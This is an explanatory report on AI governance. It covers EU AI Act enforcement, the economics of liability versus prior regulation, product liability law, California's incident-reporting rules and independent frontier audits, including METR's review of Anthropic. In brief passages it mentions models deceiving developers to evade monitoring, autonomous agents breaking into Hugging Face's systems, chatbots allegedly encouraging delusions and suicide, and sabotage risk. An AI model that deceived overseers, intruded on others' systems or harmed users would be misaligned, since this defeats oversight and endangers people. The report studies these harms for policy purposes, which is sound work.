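Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority, but the Act specifies which authority is responsible in some areas. Authorities that already inspect medical devices or toys also inspect the AI in them. Financial supervisors are responsible for AI that banks use in their financial services, which would include credit scoring. Data protection authorities are generally responsible for AI in policing and migration. Countries have chosen different kinds of authorities for other systems. Spain created a dedicated AI supervision agency, while Italy gave the task to its national cybersecurity agency. Few countries had clearly completed their designations by June 2026.

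Authorities cannot yet enforce the duties for high-risk systems, because these start to apply only in December 2027. They can already enforce the Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring. On 18 November 2026, member states shared their experiences of market surveillance and of the prohibited practices at the AI Board, where they coordinate their work on the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

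The Commission has been more visible, though in its supervision of general-purpose model providers. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. Supervision of high-risk systems is meant to begin in roughly the same way, with an incident followed by a demand for information. But these incidents had already made headlines around the world, which a faulty update to hiring software probably wouldn't do.

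The 2026 amendments postponed the duties and moved supervision of some systems, mainly those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. This should help countries with few experts, and it spares large providers from dealing with many authorities over one system. The Commission had also wanted to end the registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, but the Council and Parliament kept it. Keeping it was sensible, because authorities have to know about an exemption before they can question it.

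Another change could reduce what providers must do for AI in regulated products. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 specifying where the Act's requirements may be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. This change won't help providers of hiring or education software, which no product law covers. Their main relief is the simplified documentation for smaller companies, which will give authorities less to read when they investigate those companies.

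### The critics' case and a reply

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the technology law scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, was an early and influential criticism. They argued that standards committees, which are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making, and that providers would then judge their own compliance with the standards. Once standards for biometrics exist, even providers of biometric systems can avoid assessment by an outside body. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubted that public authorities could make up for this. The Commission had estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 additional full-time staff.

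Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, also legal scholars, object to the model on principle in *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2025), arguing that the Act treats fundamental rights too much like product safety. A laboratory can test whether a toy's paint contains too much lead, but deciding whether a ranking method treats older applicants unfairly requires a judgement about what employers may legitimately want and how much disadvantage that can justify. Smuha and Yeung think the Act leaves too many such judgements to the provider, which has an interest in the answer. Better standards would not remove this objection, nor would more inspectors unless they examined systems before release.

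Together, these arguments imply that many systems will never be independently checked. The provider declares its system compliant, victims can't see the fault, and a small authority has no reason to investigate. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers raised the same worry about general-purpose models in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about the computing power they use and the results of their evaluations.

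Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, take a more favourable view of the Commission's proposal. They suggest that the assessment before release and the monitoring afterwards can be seen together as the beginnings of a Europe-wide system for auditing AI. The proposal's requirements covered both the provider's organisation and the system itself, as an audit would. On this reading, it is unfair to judge self-assessment as the only check. The ranking company's assessment in January would establish what the software should do and how the company will monitor it, and in June the company would learn from the monitoring data that something had gone wrong.

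This answers the complaint that a single declaration cannot cover a system that changes. It is a weaker answer to concerns about independence, because the provider does both the assessment and the monitoring, and is likely to leave out of its monitoring plan whatever it overlooked in its assessment. Mökander and colleagues recognised this problem. They wanted amendments or clarification on seven points, and gave most weight to turning vague concepts into verifiable criteria and strengthening the safeguards around internal checks.

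The final Act addressed some of the critics' objections. It gave people the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, which the 2021 draft lacked, and in many cases the right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to the authority. The Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, but not to an ordinary private employer that buys the ranking software.

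The critics' prediction is still untested, since nobody has had to carry out internal control yet. If it proves right, the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses on the Annex III list by a delegated act, without a new Act, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will be difficult to judge fairly how well internal control has worked. If authorities inspect few systems, they will find few faults, and the figures could look the same as if providers had assessed their systems well.

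## Release first, with liability and controls afterwards

Developers release most AI software without any compulsory assessment, and courts or regulators act if someone complains, sues or reports an accident. This is normal in the United States. In the EU, the same is true of nearly everything outside the high-risk classes and, for now, of the ranking company too. The company must obey the laws against discrimination, but it doesn't yet have to show before release that it does.

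Supporters of this arrangement doubt that anyone can foresee the harms that matter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and thought the long-term risks hard even to imagine precisely. He still concluded, in an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". A tool for predicting sepsis gives his view some support. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. More validation of the same kind would probably not have found the fault, but patients bore the consequences of finding it in use.

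Delaying a useful system also harms people. If a diagnostic program would save 200 lives a year, six more months of assessment would mean 100 deaths it could have prevented, and nobody could identify the people who died. Officials have to explain themselves to the press and to parliament if they approve a dangerous product, but rarely if they hold back a good one. If they respond to that pressure, they will ask for more testing than the public would want if it could see the people harmed by delay as well as those harmed by dangerous products.

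Finally, liability leaves the decision with the people who know most about the product. A developer that must pay for harm has a reason to look for risks that an outsider would overlook and to fix them as cheaply as possible, and it can do so before anyone has written a standard.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad portfolio of defences against AI risks, including action outside the AI companies. They think the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. For example, a bank that can quickly reverse a fraudulent transfer is less exposed to AI-written scams, including those from a model that no regulator has examined. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so defences that depend on controlling each model will miss some.

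They do not oppose checks before release, and they accept that slowing things down can buy valuable time. On medicine, they ask how drug testing could become faster and more efficient, rather than whether to have it. They object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

### When liability is enough

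In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell (1983) used four factors to work out when a society can rely on liability and when it needs rules in advance.

The choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors. The first is who knows more about the risk. If firms know more than the authority, liability has the advantage because it lets each firm choose precautions that suit its own product. The second is whether the firm could pay for the harm it might cause. The third is whether it might escape a lawsuit, perhaps because victims cannot trace the harm to its source or because each has lost too little to sue. The fourth is administrative cost.

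Liability costs less to enforce than its reputation suggests, because courts examine only firms that have caused harm, while inspectors have to check firms whether or not anything has gone wrong. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of causing an accident, an authority that checks them all makes 1,000 inspections, while courts hear roughly ten cases. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) showed that this saving is inherent in the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took too little care. Because courts examine fewer firms, they should also look at behaviour in more detail than inspectors do, and in practice they tend to.

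Suppose a company's AI product has a 5% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and the company could cut that chance to 1% by spending $2 million on precautions. Expected harm would fall from $5 million to $1 million. The company should take the precautions, because they cost $2 million and reduce expected harm by $4 million.

A company that can pay the full $100 million will take the precautions, because they cost $2 million and reduce its expected liability by $4 million. A company with only $30 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1.5 million without the precautions and $300,000 with them. The precautions would save it $1.2 million but cost $2 million, so it skips them. A company would need at least $50 million in assets for the precautions to save it as much as they cost.

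A low chance of a lawsuit has the same effect. If victims sue only 40% of the time, precautions would save even a company with unlimited assets just $1.6 million, so it skips them. The two weaknesses also multiply. With assets of $80 million and a 60% chance of being sued, a company would save $1.92 million, slightly less than the precautions cost, although they would have been worth taking with either weakness alone.

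Most of these factors weigh against relying on liability for the ranking company. It knows its software better than any authority does, which favours liability, but it is small and may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A rejected applicant also rarely learns why an employer rejected her, so she is unlikely to sue. OpenAI or Google could pay for most accidents, but not for a pandemic that started with advice from one of their models. Once damages would be large enough to bankrupt them, the prospect of even larger damages gives them no further reason to be careful.

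Compulsory insurance can partly fix this. If the law made the company with $30 million buy cover for the full $100 million, an insurer would have to charge about $5 million without the precautions and $1 million with them. The company would then save $4 million in premiums by taking them. This works only if the insurer can observe the precautions and has some idea of the odds, and there are no past claims from which to calculate the odds of the worst AI accidents. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The resulting figures would be rough, but they might still be better than the zero a company implicitly uses when it ignores losses it could never pay.

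### Why the two work together

In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the comparison into mathematical form. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and h the harm if an accident happens. Society wants each firm to choose the x that makes

x + p(x) · h

as small as possible. This is the point at which another dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Let q be the probability that victims sue and y the firm's assets. A firm that faces only liability minimises

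x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the two amounts. It behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is, and takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or its assets are below h. Even so, more dangerous firms generally take more care than less dangerous ones, up to the limit of their assets.

A regulator can force firms to take care whatever their assets, but in Shavell's model it cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it has to set a single standard. Its best standard is the level of care that would suit a firm of average danger, which is too much for safer firms and too little for more dangerous ones.

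The earlier figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that half of all firms could cause harm of $100 million and the other half only $10 million, and that the regulator cannot tell them apart. For a firm in the safer half, the precautions prevent just $400,000 of expected harm and still cost $2 million. Requiring every firm to take them prevents an average of $2.2 million of expected harm per firm, a net gain of only $200,000. If every firm could pay in full and every victim sued, liability would lead only the dangerous half to buy the precautions, and the average net gain would rise to $1 million per firm. But if every firm had just $30 million, none would buy them under liability, and the rule would be the better choice.

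Shavell's main result is that using both liability and regulation is often best. Without liability, a regulator hesitates to lower its standard, because dangerous firms would take less care along with the safe ones. If firms are also liable, the dangerous ones with something to lose will do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then set a lower standard, which spares the safe firms some needless expense. But liability alone is enough if firms can pay in full and victims always sue, and it adds nothing to a well-chosen standard if firms have little to lose or victims hardly ever sue.

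Shavell also considered cases where the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't. A standard can then correct for firms underestimating that danger. This could apply to frontier models, since a government may have secret intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon and what help they still lack.

Uncertainty is another reason, besides ability to pay, to combine liability with regulation. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that the negligence rule can also be inefficient when developers are unsure how much care a court will demand. A careful developer that has a rough idea does a little extra to be safe, but one that is very unsure may do too little, because more testing would hardly change its chances in court. A minimum regulatory standard prevents developers from doing too little. Like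 Shavell, Kolstad and colleagues concluded that this standard should be lower than it would be without liability. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needed one further, mild assumption.

Courts have decided few cases about how much testing an AI model needs, so a developer today can only guess how much testing a judge in 2030 will consider to have been reasonable in 2026.

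D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, give another reason, which applies when money cannot fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury. If potential victims can also affect how exposed they are, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and combining it with regulation can be better. The economic case for liability as part of the system is therefore respectable, but the case for relying on it alone is much weaker where the possible harm is very large or hard to trace.

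### A model of testing and release

In Shavell's model, firms know how dangerous they are, but AI developers often don't, and they disagree with their critics about how likely harm is. Guerreiro and colleagues built a model around this uncertainty and disagreement.

The model has two periods, representing the short run and the long run. One developer sells licences to a large number of households. Using the product benefits the buyer but may also harm everyone, including people who don't use it, as when social media polarises politics. The harm grows with the number of users. The developer suffers the same harm as any household, but ignores the harm to others. It can sell to a limited group in the first period, learn from the results, and then sell to everybody or withdraw the product. The larger the group, the more likely the test is to produce information, though some uncertainty always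 remains. The developer is at least as optimistic as the rest of society, and nobody persuades it otherwise.

Imagine a society of 1,000 people, one of whom is the developer. Using the product is worth $100 to each user, and the developer charges $100 for it. If the product is harmful, each user causes $1 of harm to each of the 1,000 people. Society then loses $900 per user, but the developer earns $100 and suffers only $1 of the harm, so it has a reason to keep selling.

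The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the developer for the harm it does to others. Full liability has the same effect. If the developer has to pay the other 999 people a dollar each, it loses a lot of money on a harmful product. The tax works perfectly as long as everyone agrees on the odds.

Suppose, though, that the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the product is harmful, and the developer thinks the chance is 5%. The regulator expects each user to do $500 of damage, five times what the use is worth. The developer expects a tax bill of about $50 per user and a profit of about $50, so it releases the product. If the product turns out to be harmful, the developer will pay, but only after the harm has happened.

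The regulator could instead charge a fee in advance, based on the harm it expects. This works well enough in the second period, because the regulator can set the fee so high that nobody would release a product it considers harmful. It works less well in the first period, when developers test the product. Testing exposes people to possible harm, but developers value it more when they expect good results, so an optimistic developer wants to test on more people than the regulator would. To correct this, the fee has to match each developer's optimism. The regulator can't observe that, and asking won't help, because developers could pay less by claiming to be worried. If the regulator sets a single rate to suit the average developer, some tests will be too large and others too small.

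Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of users directly, in two stages:

1. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise it requires a test and sets the maximum number of participants. Such a controlled trial is often called a sandbox.
2. Once the results are in, the regulator either allows general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

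The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because even the most optimistic developer cannot exceed the limit. In the example, a test on ten people has an expected net cost of $4,000. If the test reveals whether the product is harmful, there is a 50% chance of learning that it is harmless and worth $100 to each of 999 households, or nearly $100,000 in total. The test is therefore well worth its cost, while immediate release to everybody would be reckless. Within the model, this policy gives the best possible outcome, even if the law limits how much developers can be made to pay.

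Financial regulators already use something similar. Guerreiro and colleagues mention the sandbox that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up in 2015, which more than 50 other regulators have since adopted in some form. They also mention pilot programmes that let self-driving cars operate only in defined areas. The AI Act provides for sandboxes too, but entering one is voluntary for providers.

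### How the recommendation changed

In the first version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reached a rather different conclusion. They assumed that developers and regulators agree on the odds and that a test fully reveals the harm, but they let the developer choose how novel its algorithm would be. The more an algorithm differs from existing ones, the more uncertain its effects are.

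Under these assumptions, approval was not enough. A regulator could block a harmful product, but the developer would still have built something riskier than society wanted, because it bore so little of the possible harm. Unlimited liability solved the whole problem. If the law capped a developer's payments at its revenue, liability alone fell short, but combining it with mandatory testing came close to the best outcome without requiring permission to release, as long as tests were cheap.

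In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Sergio Rebelo said that testing every algorithm would be wasteful, like running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill had changed colour. He said the regulator could exempt algorithms that were close to existing ones, and liability would discourage developers from taking wild risks with the others.

In the 2025 version, approval is sufficient and unlimited liability is not, the reverse of the earlier result. The result changed because the 2025 version adds disagreement about the odds, which weakens liability, and drops the developer's choice of novelty, which was why approval failed. *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a further version posted on the preprint server SSRN in May 2026, keeps the 2025 conclusion in its abstract.

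Real developers both disagree with regulators and choose how far to depart from existing systems, but neither the 2023 nor the 2025 model includes both features. It is therefore too early to conclude from the 2025 result that approval makes liability unnecessary. Combining a limited trial, approval and liability would address the problems in both models, though nobody seems to have shown that this is the best policy when the problems occur together.

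The model also makes two other questionable assumptions, that welfare should be measured by society's beliefs about harm and that the regulator shares those beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the same policy delays or blocks a good product, and the people who would have benefited never find out. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge related difficulties, such as the risk that large firms will capture the regulator and the problem of measuring social harm at all.

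The model also assumes that withdrawal ends the harm. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can switch it off, but once it publishes the system's parameters, anyone who has downloaded them can go on using it. Kellogg Insight made the related point that the type of algorithm behind ChatGPT is already part of many other applications. The economist Joshua Gans has argued that learning about AI's harms by using it may justify faster adoption, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that this holds only if adoption remains reversible. AI systems with openly published parameters would therefore have to be tried out before publication.

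### What coronary stents show

These theories are hard to test on AI because no two large markets have yet applied different entry rules to the same AI products for long enough. Medical devices allow such a comparison. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), the economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold narrowed arteries open. Before selling a new stent in the United States, a manufacturer generally had to run large clinical trials showing that it was safe and effective. The EU required much less evidence of effectiveness. European patients got new stents earlier and had more to choose from, but their doctors knew less about them.

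Grennan and Town used data on the prices and quantities of stents that American and European hospitals bought between 2004 and 2013 to study how the use of a new stent changed in the months after its launch. If doctors are still learning how good a stent is, they begin cautiously, and its use then rises or falls as they see results. Grennan and Town saw this pattern in Europe but much less in the United States, where doctors had already learned much about the stents from trials.

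They then estimated a model in which doctors choose among stents of uncertain quality and update their opinions, while manufacturers decide which products are worth bringing to market. They used it to calculate what would happen if a regulator required longer or shorter trials. More testing gives doctors better information, but it delays access and keeps some products off the market because the trials cost too much. They found that American requirements were close to the level that gave patients and manufacturers the greatest total benefit, and that by this measure the EU let stents onto the market too early.

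The most important result for releasing first is Grennan and Town's estimate that active surveillance after release could raise the total benefit by as much as 24%. If doctors could learn as much from routine use as from a trial, regulators could allow products onto the market sooner and lose little information. This gain requires somebody to collect and analyse the data rather than just wait for complaints.

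Stents may be a favourable case. A cardiologist uses many of them and sees some of the patients again, while an employer that uses ranking software never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A stent also stays the same after approval. The estimates cover only one product, and the EU has since tightened its requirements for medical devices. Even with these limits, the estimates show that a strict entry rule can be worth its delays, and that a more permissive one needs good monitoring to match it.

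### Liability law as it stands

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mostly on ordinary state liability law. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a wave of litigation over harm connected with chatbots. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". By Shavell's criteria, these cases suit liability fairly well, because the alleged harm is severe, the families know which product was involved, and the company has money. But the families will find it difficult to prove that the chatbot caused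 the harm.

The EU has tried to make such proof easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive states that software, including AI systems, is a product, but it exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

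Liability under the directive does not depend on negligence. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

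For a patient harmed by diagnostic software, the disclosure duty may matter most. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
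- the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that the defect or link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

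These rules mainly address the third of Shavell's factors, the chance of escaping a lawsuit. A company gains little by hiding its test results if doing so creates a presumption against it. The directive also makes liability and prior regulation depend on each other, which the economic models support. Once the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, breaching them could probably support a presumption of defect. Until then, victims have fewer mandatory AI requirements to cite.

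The directive does less about companies that can't pay, and it imposes no general duty to insure. If nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through special schemes, but these schemes give companies no reason to be careful.

The directive also leaves out much of the harm that AI in hiring or lending can do. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Discrimination and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves. A rejected applicant therefore can't use the directive against the ranking company. She would have to rely on discrimination law, and in practice on whatever evidence she can get from the employer. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to ease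 fault-based claims but withdrew it in 2025.

### Incident reporting in California

Lawsuits reveal harm late, and settlements may keep the details secret, so authorities that regulate products after release need another way to learn about problems. The best-known American incident-reporting law for frontier models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report.

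The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is the theft or alteration of a model's parameters, or unauthorised access to them, and the second is a developer's loss of control over a model. Both count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk, in outline, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This requires no injury, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

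Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's parameters if nobody had been hurt. Goyal and colleagues point out that the law also did not require a report when autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are broader in one important respect, since they will also count breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents.

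A narrow definition is useful because requiring developers to report every odd output would overwhelm a small office and might discourage companies from looking closely at their own models. But near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone is harmed, so reports of them are valuable to a system that depends on learning after release. SB 53 lets developers report incidents that they don't have to report, and it gives the public a way to report incidents too. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, but how much it contains will depend largely on what developers choose to report.

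## Repeated independent audits throughout a system's life

Incident reports reach an authority only after something has gone wrong and the developer has recognised it. Independent auditors who return periodically could find weaknesses earlier, including ones the developer has missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for such audits at companies that develop frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

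Brundage and colleagues argue for repeated audits partly because frontier systems change quickly. A system's behaviour depends on the model, but also on its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the tools it can use. A developer can change any of these without retraining the model, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state with each finding the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If a condition no longer holds, the finding lapses or counts for less until auditors reassess it.

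An auditor of the ranking software might find in January that it treats groups of applicants alike, and state that the finding holds only while the model stays the same. The finding would then lapse on the day of the June update, before anyone knew that one group's rankings had dropped. Employers would learn that no independent auditor currently vouched for the software, though not that it had become unfair.

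An accurate audit of one product can also miss risks elsewhere in the company. Developers run many models at once, and an internal one may have broader permissions than the public product. Safe components can combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when other software splits the work into many small steps. Even if the public product is well secured, thieves may be able to copy the model's parameters from a poorly protected research server and run it without any filters.

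Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole, including its governance, such as who can approve a release, and its computing hardware, since a gap in the usage records could point to an undisclosed training run. They would leave most of the auditing to private firms and non-profits, because governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts. Public authorities would set minimum rules for auditors and punish those who are negligent.

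Some evidence suggests that outsiders find things developers miss. Government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and identified safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But these were pre-release tests, so they don't show how much repeated audits would add.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

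| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus the model's written reasoning | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of training and test logs, power to remove all safeguards | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
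| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and inspection of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

A level 1 audit covers one system and the company decisions closely related to it. The auditors run their own tests and read a limited amount of confidential material, but they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious mismatch between the company's policy and its documents, but they would miss a model that the company had not mentioned.

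At level 2, the audit extends to the company's wider practices, and the auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, ask staff in several departments how decisions are really made, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks can reveal carelessness or cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

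Level 3 covers all the company's activities. Auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they follow large training runs and releases as they happen. They verify every important safety claim directly, so they rely very little on what the company tells them. They still have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

Level 4 is for cases where the company may be cheating and has plenty of money to do it. Several audit teams work independently of each other, inspect buildings without warning and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

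In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Auditors at these levels must know that they have seen everything important, which is hard when an employee could carry a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level is likely to detect deliberate fraud, so for now audits protect better against careless developers than dishonest ones.

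### How often to check

Auditors cannot re-examine a whole company every day, and much of it changes slowly anyway. Brundage and colleagues match the frequency of checks to the speed of change:

- **Periodic reviews**, perhaps once or twice a year, cover slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture, security and the procedure for approving releases.
- **Reviews triggered by events** follow a training run, a release or a serious incident. Auditors check whether the company applied its controls and whether its decisions about risk were sound.
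- **Automated monitoring** covers settings, outputs and patterns of use, which can change daily. It records changes and alerts the auditors if the system moves outside the limits that the audit covered.

The three kinds of check support each other. Suppose a company bars its models from using a new tool until they have passed a test for misuse, and an annual review finds this rule sound. Monitoring later shows that the public version of a model can now browse the web. This triggers a review, in which the auditors ask for the test results. If nobody ran the test, the auditors also have to reconsider their earlier finding about the rule.

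Under the EU's internal control procedure, the provider is the first to decide whether an update needs a new assessment. Here, the auditors would hear of the change directly. They would still need to know which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on this, including on how large a gain in capability should reopen an audit. Customers will stop paying attention if a low threshold makes findings lapse too often, but will rely on outdated findings if the threshold is too high.

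In information security and aviation, certificate holders already have to keep meeting certain conditions, but frontier developers may change their systems far more often than an airline changes its operations. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments of frontier AI were still one-off exercises at the end of 2025, and companies often updated their systems without giving assessors access to evaluate them again.

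### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The work of METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is an example of repeated scrutiny of one developer. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage, and let METR read unredacted drafts of the argument.

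In May 2026 METR (2026) examined a later Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the size and framing of a survey the report relied on. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Six months later, METR tried to measure that speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though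 Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. But Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. The assessment resembled a level 2 audit in its length and use of interviews, but addressed a much narrower question.

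Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks with gradable results and is less informative about open-ended work. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

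The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the data. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR also asked how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so colleagues skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now tested many more. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. Researchers who work faster may also still have to wait for a training run to finish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

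The assessment also shows what deep access can add. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

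Readers of METR's assessment face a similar difficulty because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details.

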